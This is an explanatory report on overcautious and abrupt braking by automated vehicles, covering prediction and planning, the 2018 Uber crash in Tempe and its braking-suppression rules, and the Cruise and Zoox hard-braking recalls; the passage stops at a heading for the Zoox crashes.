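# Overcautious and abrupt defensive driving by automated vehicles: the incidents and what they show

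## What a self-driving car assumes about other road users

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving within set conditions, such as one mapped city in ordinary weather. SAE International, an engineering body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses the term ADS only for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system signals. Robotaxis, the driverless taxis that Waymo and a few other companies run in American cities, are Level 4 and need nobody at the wheel. Because nobody will brake if the software fails to, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) treats crash avoidance as part of what an ADS does.

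To avoid crashes, a self-driving car has to allow for what other people may do next. It will eventually hit someone if it allows for too little. When it allows for too much, it brakes for dangers that never arrive, and the driver behind may run into it, or it stops in the road and stays there, blocking traffic that may include a fire engine. Critics usually call such driving overcautious.

Picture a cyclist waiting at the kerb, one foot on the ground, while a robotaxi comes towards her at 50 km/h. If the software assumes that she may ride out at any moment, the car brakes. If it assumes that she will wait, the car drives on. ("Assumes" is shorthand. The assumption may be a limit that an engineer typed in, or a tendency that a model picked up from its training data.)

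### Perceiving, predicting and planning

Waymo (2024) describes a sequence common to the field, in which its system perceives the road and the people on it, predicts what those people will do, and plans the car's movement. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice of building these as separate modules to the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a US military contest for driverless vehicles. Developers now often train the parts together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car, which a separate layer of onboard software then checks. The system still has to perceive, predict and plan, and each task involves some assumption about other road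 users, such as cyclists.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that perception software splits the scene into dozens of separate objects, including vehicles, pedestrians, traffic cones and the road surface. The software gives each object a class, which affects how the system predicts it will move. If a cyclist is labeled a pedestrian because she is standing astride her bicycle, the system will predict that she moves at walking pace. According to Wang and colleagues, prediction models typically receive only the most likely class, and most of them treat an object as either present or absent, even when the detector was unsure. They cite one research system that passed along the class probabilities instead, which improved its predictions when the class was in doubt.

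The prediction system then produces several possible futures for the cyclist, each with a likelihood. A model that must output a single path tends to average the alternatives. Wang and colleagues give the example of a forecast halfway between turning right and going straight on. For the cyclist, the average of staying put and crossing would place her a little way into the lane, where she would be very unlikely to stop. There are two unknowns, whether she means to cross and how fast she would go if she did.

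The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, has to select which of a cyclist's possible movements the car will guard against and which it will disregard. An assumption about the cyclist leads most directly to braking at this step. The planner also depends on the driver behind, who may not have left enough room to stop. The cyclist is watching the car too, and may be waiting only because it is still coming, so a car that slows down for her can change what she does.

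### Worst-case and reasonable-behaviour assumptions

A self-driving car can make a *worst-case assumption*, that another road user may do anything physically possible, or a *reasonable-behaviour assumption*, that the road user will stay within stated limits, such as a maximum speed or rate of acceleration. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation on an engineering standard for these assumptions, argues for limits by questioning whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian beside the road to suddenly jump sideways into traffic.

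The IEEE 2846 standard calls for developers to allow for behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable". In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) take that to mean "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", and try to quantify it. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, which contained 173 cases of a cyclist crossing, or about to cross, in front of a car away from any crosswalk. The cyclists' highest forward acceleration was 2.36 metres per second squared.

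If the cyclist is two metres from the car's path and sets off at that rate, she reaches it in about 1.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 18 metres in that time. Hard braking on a dry road, at around 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in 14 metres. So if she sets off when the car is 18 metres away, the system has roughly 0.3 seconds to detect the movement and apply the brakes. At 30 km/h, with the car again 1.3 seconds away, it would have about 0.7 seconds. Gentle braking from 50 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 32 metres, so to be both safe and smooth, the planner has to start slowing the car before she shows any sign of moving.

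Setting the limit takes judgement, and an assumption about reasonable behaviour can move towards the worst case. Certad and colleagues set each limit at the maximum they observed, so the most extreme rider determines it. Their top speed for crossing cyclists is 13.13 metres per second, or 47 km/h. More hours of video can raise this maximum but not lower it. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard prescribes neither a conformity test nor how the automated car itself should behave, so the standard does not settle where to put the limit either.

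### False alarms and misses

A *false alarm* is a response to a danger that does not exist, and a *miss* is a late response, or none, to a real one. A miss mostly harms the person ahead, here the cyclist, and can kill her. The harm from a false alarm is spread more widely. Passengers lurch against their seat belts, the driver behind has to brake or hits the car, and if the car stays stopped, everyone in the queue loses time. Most false alarms do very little harm, but there can be a great many of them, so the number of errors is a poor guide to which setting is safer.

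Slowing down for a cyclist may be sensible given what the sensors can detect at the time, even if she never leaves the kerb and the slowdown looks like a false alarm in hindsight. Careful human drivers also slow down for many people who then stay where they are.

If perception and prediction stay the same, reducing needless braking usually increases failures to brake when necessary, and vice versa. Suppose that ten out of 10,000 waiting cyclists ride out, that the software scores how likely each one is to do so, and that the planner brakes when the score is above a certain level. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism.

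| Rule | Rides out, car brakes | Rides out, car does not brake (miss) | Stays, car brakes (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at a low score | 9 | 1 | 500 |
| Brake only at a high score | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| Brake only at a high score, with better prediction | 9 | 1 | 50 |

Raising the threshold removes 450 false alarms and adds three misses. The only way to remove the false alarms without adding misses is to make the scores more informative, for instance by including whether a rider has put her foot on the pedal or looked over her shoulder. Even then, the car brakes for more than five cyclists who stay for every one who rides out, because riding out is so rare.

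A car can better predict a person's behaviour by watching for longer. Wang and colleagues describe methods that update an estimate of a person's intentions with each new observation, and others in which the car makes a small move to see how people react. But at 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres for every second it spends watching. In 2018 an Uber test car whose software delayed emergency braking for one second, while it checked whether a danger was real, struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

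A better score on a prediction benchmark does not guarantee better driving. Wang and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks supply clean perception data and never test how the planner uses the forecasts. They also find that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel or complicated ones. If this holds for cars on the road, the same software could be too cautious at an ordinary kerb and not cautious enough in an unfamiliar place, and no single threshold would fix both problems.

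### Hard braking, hesitation and immobilisation

"Overcautious" covers several behaviours that need separate treatment. One is hard braking, meaning deceleration above a stated threshold, whether or not the situation warranted it. For a second or two, hard braking puts the car at risk of being hit from behind, and how abruptly the car slows matters as much as whether it slows.

Hesitation is gentler than abrupt braking but can confuse people more. The car gives way when it doesn't need to, or starts and then stops again. Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026), in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, cite earlier research that identified "stops, proceeds, stops again" as a recurring sequence in crashes at intersections. They studied 555 crashes of cars run by Waymo and by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. From the crash narratives, they concluded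 that automated cars had violated other drivers' expectations by hesitating in turns where a driver has to pick a gap in traffic. Human drivers had also violated the cars' expectations by running red lights and stop signs. Because the data include only crashes, they don't show how often a car hesitates without a crash following.

In immobilisation, the car stops in the road and does not move on without help. The car might stop for a cyclist and fail to understand when she waves it through, so neither of them moves. It might also stop because of a broken sensor or a closed street, without making any prediction about another person.

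Engineers call the stopped state that an ADS should seek when it cannot or should not continue a trip the *minimal risk condition*. Stopping on a wide shoulder with the hazard lights on clearly qualifies, but whether stopping in a live traffic lane does is disputed. A 2022 commentary for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that SAE's definition is nearly circular, because it makes the condition depend on what the particular system can manage. A car that could only stop in its lane would then achieve its minimal risk condition every time. The commentary proposes separating the state a car can attain from the state people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best anyone could do. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors and the car can no longer find the shoulder, the ADS has failed, even though stopping in the lane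 may still be the best available move.

A car in difficulty can also request *remote assistance*, which AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, defines as guidance from a remote person who does not directly control the vehicle. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that encounters an odd arrangement of cones and sends staff a question about which lane they close. Staff can answer or propose a path, and the car can reject the advice. If it stays stuck, a roadside crew retrieves it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects to the company's account of the assistants' role and calls them drivers "in a very real sense".

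The people who provide remote assistance do not watch each car continuously; they respond when a car sends a request. The signal takes only a fraction of a second, but a person still has to look at the scene and think. Remote assistance can therefore end a standoff with a cyclist, but it is too slow for deciding whether to brake for one.

### How incidents in the United States become public

Most public crash data on these cars come from reports required under a Standing General Order, which the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first issued in 2021. Named companies must report crashes that meet certain thresholds of harm or damage if the automated driving system (ADS) was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), they must report the most serious crashes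 within five days and the rest monthly. The order's definition of a crash includes those in which the automated car touched nothing but allegedly contributed by braking or steering. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes in the reports from July 2021 to June 2025.

These reports leave out overcautious driving that does not lead to a crash. The order requires no report if the robotaxi brakes hard for the cyclist and the driver behind stops in time, or if a car blocks a junction for twenty minutes without a collision. The companies write the narratives themselves and can ask NHTSA to keep parts confidential. They also do not have to disclose fleet size or mileage, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, so the reports alone cannot be used to calculate a crash rate.

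NHTSA can look into incidents that didn't involve a crash through a *defect investigation*, an inquiry into whether a group of vehicles has a safety fault. Members of the public can petition for one. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed through school zones and includes three video links. The agency opened a review in October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition.

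An investigation may end in a *recall*, in which the manufacturer declares a safety defect and remedies it. For an ADS, the remedy is usually a software update, which may not require taking the car to a garage. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes one case that ended in a recall. Avride was running automated cars in Texas with safety monitors aboard, and NHTSA began investigating it in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles whose software could make them change lanes without yielding.

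A recall does not prove that the remedy works. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a follow-up inquiry NHTSA opened in November 2026 into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for having its corrective software fully in place.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates individual accidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations. It cannot order a recall, but its investigators can obtain vehicle data and interview the people who built the system, which lets them reconstruct what the software detected and when it responded.

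## The 2018 Uber crash and the suppression of emergency braking

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h). Its sensors had first detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The operator at the wheel, whom Uber employed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

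Uber had also restricted the software's own braking because it worried that the car would brake violently for dangers that did not exist. The fullest accounts of how those restrictions worked are the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its technical companion, the *Vehicle Automation Report*.

### From detection to impact

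The car was heading north in the right-hand through lane. Herzberg was walking east, from the car's left to its right, and had to cross two turn lanes just beginning to form and then the left through lane. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median kerb and the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The NTSB reconstructed the rest from the car's logs. Uber labelled unknown objects "other".

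| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
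| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds, at first for a planned right turn at the next intersection rather than for Herzberg.

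Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the pedestrian would either stay where she was or travel north with the traffic, although she was walking across the road the whole time. At 1.5 seconds, it detected an object partly in the car's lane, classified it as stationary, and planned to steer around it to the right, the direction she was walking. About 0.3 seconds later, she was fully in the car's path, the plan was no longer valid, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

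### Lost history and a missing goal

Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its goal and its tracking history, which was the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's class and position, so a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was generally assigned the goal of following that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

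Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's history. Herzberg's earlier positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road, but the software reclassified her several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact alone, and each time it treated her as a new object. It could not measure a new object's direction of travel, which is why "stationary" recurs in the table.

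The software also gave pedestrians no explicit goal when they were away from a crosswalk, so it did not start by considering that they might mean to cross. It could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction if it kept detecting and classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB linked this failure too to the missing crosswalk, explaining that Uber's design did not account for jaywalking.

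The lost history may not have caused the wrong prediction by itself. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle for a full second, long enough to build up some history, but it kept predicting that she would travel up the left lane. It seems to have given the goal of following the lane more weight than the sensor data. If so, Uber needed to change the goals as well as keep the history, and it later did both.

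Uber's reasonable-behaviour assumption was much too narrow. The company had good reason to expect mid-block crossings. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained those operators on a closed course with motorised dummy pedestrians. The median beside the crash site had a decorative brick X that looked like a footpath, although there were signs against crossing there. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, and nearly 75% happen in the dark. Developers now have formal safety models that define the behaviour a car should allow for, but they could have included this case without one.

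### The braking rules

When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, three of Uber's rules determined what the car did next.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum. Uber defined an emergency as any situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding either limit.

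In an emergency, the software held back the planned braking for one second, a step called *action suppression*, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. This delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert her when it began.

If the hazard was still there after one second, the software calculated whether it could prevent the collision without exceeding the two limits. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

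In Tempe, the software suppressed emergency braking from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. It then calculated that it could not prevent the crash within its limits, so it sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Because of a small communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had started by then. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the collision.

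These rules made hard braking very unlikely in a real emergency, even though they appeared to allow it. Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a stationary object 28 metres away. To stop in time, it has to brake at just over 7 metres per second squared, so the software classifies the situation as an emergency and delays braking for one second. By then the object is 8 metres away, and stopping would take 25 metres per second squared, more than twice what an ordinary car's tyres can manage. The software would then calculate that it could not prevent the crash, and so would not brake hard. It could brake fully only if the danger had eased during the one-second wait.

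In its May 2018 *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, the NTSB relayed Uber's explanation that emergency braking was "not enabled" while the computer was driving. Its final report describes braking that Uber had delayed and restricted but not switched off entirely. For a pedestrian who keeps walking into the car's path, this difference has little practical effect.

Other details also changed between the preliminary and final reports. The preliminary report put the recognition of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and the emergency threshold at 6.5 metres per second squared, while the final report gives 1.2 seconds and 7 metres per second squared. The first classification changed from "unknown object" to "vehicle". The preliminary report also said that Uber had not designed the system to alert the operator, but the system did give an alert, though only after the suppression had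 ended.

Press coverage of the preliminary report added some confusion. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's "automatic braking system was disabled", which was true of Volvo's built-in system. Uber's own software had separate braking rules, and Uber had different reasons for them.

### Uber's reason and its earlier crashes

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because false alarms from its unfinished software could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres. The preliminary report gives a similar reason, to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior".

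That worry was reasonable. The software had given Herzberg three different labels in under five seconds, and braking at full force every time such a system detected a threat might have endangered the people behind the car. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a developmental system. It objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking to soften a crash, which together left the car with less protection.

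Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. Twenty-five of those were rear-end crashes and eight were sideswipes. Uber's car was the striking vehicle only twice. Once it hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, and once the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. In the remaining two incidents, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped Uber car.

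That list does not show that abrupt braking caused the rear-end crashes. The NTSB did not report how hard the Uber cars were braking before each one, or how many miles the fleet had driven, and any car that often stops in city traffic will sometimes be hit from behind. A company might well have concluded from the list that its cars were more likely to be hit than to hit someone, and that abrupt braking needed fixing, but Uber did not cite these crashes as its reason for the suppression.

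Even if abrupt braking caused most of the 37 incidents, they are too few to reveal much about rare and severe errors. A fleet can go a long time without meeting a pedestrian whom its software fails to recognise, at night, while its operator is looking away. Until that happens, the record includes only the harm from false alarms. Uber could have counted how often suppression prevented needless braking and how often it delayed braking for a real hazard, but the NTSB published no such count, so nobody outside the company can work out how much the suppression helped.

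### What braking could have achieved

The logs contain enough data to estimate how fast the car would have hit Herzberg under different braking rules. The estimates below are this report's calculations, not the NTSB's.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Its recorded speeds imply that it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If a car starts at speed *v*₀ and brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d*, its final speed *v* is given by *v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*. With immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, *v*² would have been about 60, and the car would have hit at 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph.

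The jerk limit changes that result a great deal. If braking builds up from zero at 5 metres per second cubed, the car loses only 2.5*t*² metres per second in *t* seconds, so it reaches Herzberg after about 1.23 seconds and hits her at 35 mph. The car was already slowing at about 0.9 metres per second squared for its turn, and if the braking had built up from there, it would have hit her at about 31 mph.

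Both estimates also depend on removing the rule against braking hard when that would only make a crash less severe. With that rule in place, the software would have calculated that it could not stop in time and slowed the car gradually. The table shows the effect of each rule when it is the only one left in force. The maximum deceleration is 7 metres per second squared throughout.

| Rules in force | Impact speed |
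|---|---|
| All three, as in the crash | 39 mph (recorded) |
| Only the one-second suppression | about 37 mph |
| Only the rule against braking to soften a crash | about 35 mph, if "gradual" means 3 m/s² |
| Only the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 31 to 35 mph |
| None of the three, but a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 22 to 23 mph |
| None of the three | about 17 mph |

Any one of the rules alone would have been enough to keep the impact speed above 30 mph. Removing only the suppression would have brought the alert and the gradual slowdown forward by one second, a much smaller change than "Uber delayed the brakes by a second" suggests. The operator would have heard the alert 1.2 seconds before impact, at about the time she looked up anyway.

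The bottom row is a lower bound, because no car can go from light braking to 7 metres per second squared instantly. The row above it, which uses the jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash, is more realistic. Differences of this size matter to a pedestrian because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed. At 17 mph a car has about a fifth of the energy it has at 39 mph, while at 35 mph it still has four-fifths.

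The calculation also assumes that Herzberg would still have been in front of the car. If the car had braked immediately at the maximum rate, it would have reached her path more than four-tenths of a second later than it did. At walking pace, she would have moved a little over half a metre further in that time, which might or might not have been enough to get her out of the way.

To stop within 22.3 metres, the car would have had to decelerate at about 8.4 metres per second squared. That was more than Uber allowed, but Tempe police determined that this car could average about 9 on that stretch of road. In principle, then, it could still have stopped just short of the pedestrian, but only if full braking had begun as soon as the software recognised the emergency.

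### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, sold under the name City Safety. It worked when a person was driving and switched off automatically when Uber's ADS took over. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for this. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's command if both sent one. Neither reason involved false alarms.

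After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, with small changes in her walking speed and angle. In the simulations, City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

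Volvo's system started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. It was hardly more cautious about when to brake, but it braked hard. The earlier start also helped a good deal. With immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, starting the author's calculation at 1.4 seconds instead of 1.2 lowers the impact speed from about 17 mph to about 8 mph, close to Volvo's worst cases.

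Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The simulated results also look slightly better than the system's specifications allow. According to the NTSB, City Safety could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, but going from about 44 mph to under 10 mph requires a larger reduction.

Outside tests support the general finding, if not the exact numbers. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, which runs Europe's main crash-test programme, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment. That car, travelling at up to 37 mph, avoided an adult crossing the road. The NTSB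 concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed all three braking rules. It had phased out action suppression, first shortening the delay to less than a second and testing the effect. It had also allowed the software to brake hard to make unavoidable crashes less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.

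Uber also changed the prediction software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on while the automated driving system was driving. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should take priority when both sent braking commands.

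At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross. The new version would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The car could then have stopped with gentle braking, at less than 3 metres per second squared, so the rules for emergencies would not have applied. The simulation included all of Uber's changes to the software, so its result can't be used to tell how much any one of them contributed.

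Removing the suppression should, in theory, have caused more needless hard braking, but Uber told the NTSB it had seen no such increase. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the company itself and from a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. At Uber's maximum braking rate, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 29 metres from 45 mph, so at the lower speed the software can track an uncertain object for longer before it must brake. Uber's result therefore does not show that the same rules would have worked as well at the speeds its cars had been driving in Tempe. Later recalls of Cruise and Zoox vehicles for unexpected hard braking showed that false alarms remained a problem for other developers.

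### How much the suppression explains

By the time the suppression began, the software had already spent 4.4 of its 5.6 seconds making wrong predictions. By the author's arithmetic, a car that respected both of Uber's limits could still have stopped for Herzberg if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software expected a bicycle to continue up the left lane. A correct prediction then would have let the car stop with a few metres to spare, so the situation would not have counted as an emergency and the software would not have suppressed braking.

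The emergency arose because the system failed to predict Herzberg's path. The car then hit her at 39 mph, rather than about 20 mph, because of its braking rules. She might have survived at the lower speed, as people often do, but nobody can establish that from the logs.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the ADS as the probable cause, rather than either of the failures described above. It attributed her inattention to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Investigators who visited the site at night found that the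 streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough.

The NTSB named Uber's safety culture as a contributing factor. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and it rarely reviewed video from the cameras pointed at its operators. In the autumn of 2017 it also went from two people in each car to one. A second person might have noticed the hazard or the operator's phone use. The other two contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

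The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and its reasoning leaves much of the responsibility with Uber, though its conclusion can look like blaming the operator for engineers' decisions. The report cites decades of research showing that people are very bad at monitoring automation that nearly always works, and that they get worse as it becomes more reliable. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the ADS driving. Uber had made her the main safeguard in an emergency, and had designed the car to give her no alert during the second when her intervention was most needed.

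Alerting the operator when the suppression began would have been an easy improvement. A false alert does far less harm than false braking, though operators would learn to ignore the alerts if too many were false. In this crash the alert would have come too late to help much, but in a slower emergency it would have given an operator a better chance to react.

The NTSB's reasoning depends on a human operator being at the wheel. Suppressing a doubtful emergency manoeuvre may be an acceptable compromise if the operator can be relied on to brake when the software does not. A robotaxi has no such backup, so the same delay would be much harder to justify.

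None of the NTSB's six recommendations set out how an automated car should brake. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test these vehicles, and to evaluate the assessments. It asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing risks such as inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to the administrators as closed in December 2020 and the one to Uber in April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit. It gives no closing date for the two addressed to NHTSA.

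In 2020, prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. According to KTNV, a conviction would have meant at least a year in prison. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

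## The Cruise and Zoox recalls for unexpected hard braking

Uber had restricted its car's brakes because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake unnecessarily. Cruise and Zoox cars did sometimes brake hard without needing to, and people behind ran into them. Cruise recalled its whole American fleet of 1,194 vehicles in August 2024, and Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025. NHTSA had already opened a defect investigation into each company's cars because of crash reports that the companies filed under the Standing General Order (SGO).

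| | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA investigation | PE22-014 | PE24-015 |
| Opened | 12 December 2022 | 10 May 2024 |
| Recall | 24E-067, filed 9 August 2024 | 25E-019, filed 13 March 2025 |
| Vehicles recalled | 1,194 | 258 |
| Hard-braking events in NHTSA's closing summary | 7,632 | No figure |
| Crashes to which NHTSA found the cars contributed | 10 | 4 |
| Crashes with injuries | 4 | 3 |

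All seven injury crashes involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. A driver who runs into the back of a car at low speed may only bend a bumper, but a motorcyclist who does so usually falls off.

### Cruise and the people behind its cars

NHTSA's investigation began with three crashes in which, according to the agency, a Cruise car braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind, who then hit it. Two of the crashes caused injuries. All three cars had a human supervisor on board. The investigation also covered Cruise cars that had become immobilised.

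In a statement printed in Ars Technica's *Do Cruise's AVs brake-check other drivers?* (2022), Cruise responded that it had driven nearly 700,000 fully autonomous miles without a life-threatening injury. That was a fair point about its overall record, but it had little bearing on these crashes, which nobody had alleged were life-threatening. They also happened under human supervision, so they presumably fell outside the miles Cruise was counting.

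NHTSA then sent Cruise a long data request that asked for every occasion on which the software had braked at more than 0.4 g (3.92 m/s²). A car braking at that rate from 25 mph stops in about 16 metres. This is firm braking, but it is only a little over half the maximum that Uber had allowed, and a careful driver might brake that hard when a traffic light changes at an awkward moment.

Within that total, NHTSA asked for a separate count of braking "at least partially in response to" a road user whose front end was not ahead of the Cruise car's, meaning anyone behind or alongside it. For each such incident in 2022, Cruise had to supply video, a timeline starting 30 seconds beforehand, the path its software had predicted for each road user who influenced the braking, and the software's confidence in that prediction. This evidence, similar to what the NTSB used to reconstruct the Tempe crash,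 would show whether the braking made sense given the information the software had.

NHTSA released few details of its Cruise investigation. When it closed the investigation on 20 August 2024, it published a two-page summary that gives a total of 7,632 hard-braking events. The agency counted these "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so the total includes an unknown number of cases in which a Cruise car was right to brake hard, such as for a child in the road. NHTSA also determined that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes.

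The counts of hard stops and crashes may not cover the same period, so their ratio, about one crash per 760 hard stops, may not be a reliable crash rate. NHTSA's table lists 7,626 events from Cruise and ten from crash reports, for a total of 7,632 without duplicates. These figures imply that six of the ten crashes were missing from Cruise's list of events, even though another row of the table shows that Cruise reported all ten. This may be because the data request stopped at the end of 2022, while the crashes continued into 2023.

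### The three causes Cruise named

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) describes a car that may brake unexpectedly, "in rare circumstances", when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approaches from behind. Cruise gave three possible causes.

One is that the software mispredicts where a close follower is about to go. A cyclist coming up fast behind a car may stay behind it, pass on either side, or pass and cut in front. These movements look nearly the same until the last second or so, and the software has to choose how to respond before the paths diverge.

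Another cause is that the sensors become less precise when the follower is very close. Cruise did not explain why. Perhaps sensors high on a car have a poor view of a bicycle just behind the bumper, which would make the cyclist's position and direction uncertain. If so, this imprecision would contribute to the misprediction, because a small error in the cyclist's measured direction becomes a large error in where the software expects them to be a second later.

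The last cause is an ordinary false alarm, in which the software reacts to a supposed danger ahead. The person behind has nothing to do with that danger and matters only because they are too close to stop.

Cruise did not say how many crashes each cause accounted for. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), the standard form for the same recall, lists the description of the cause as "NR", for "not reported". But in all three crashes that started the investigation, the car was reacting to the road user behind it. This suggests misprediction, perhaps made worse by poor sensing, rather than false alarms about the road ahead.

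### The two Zoox crashes

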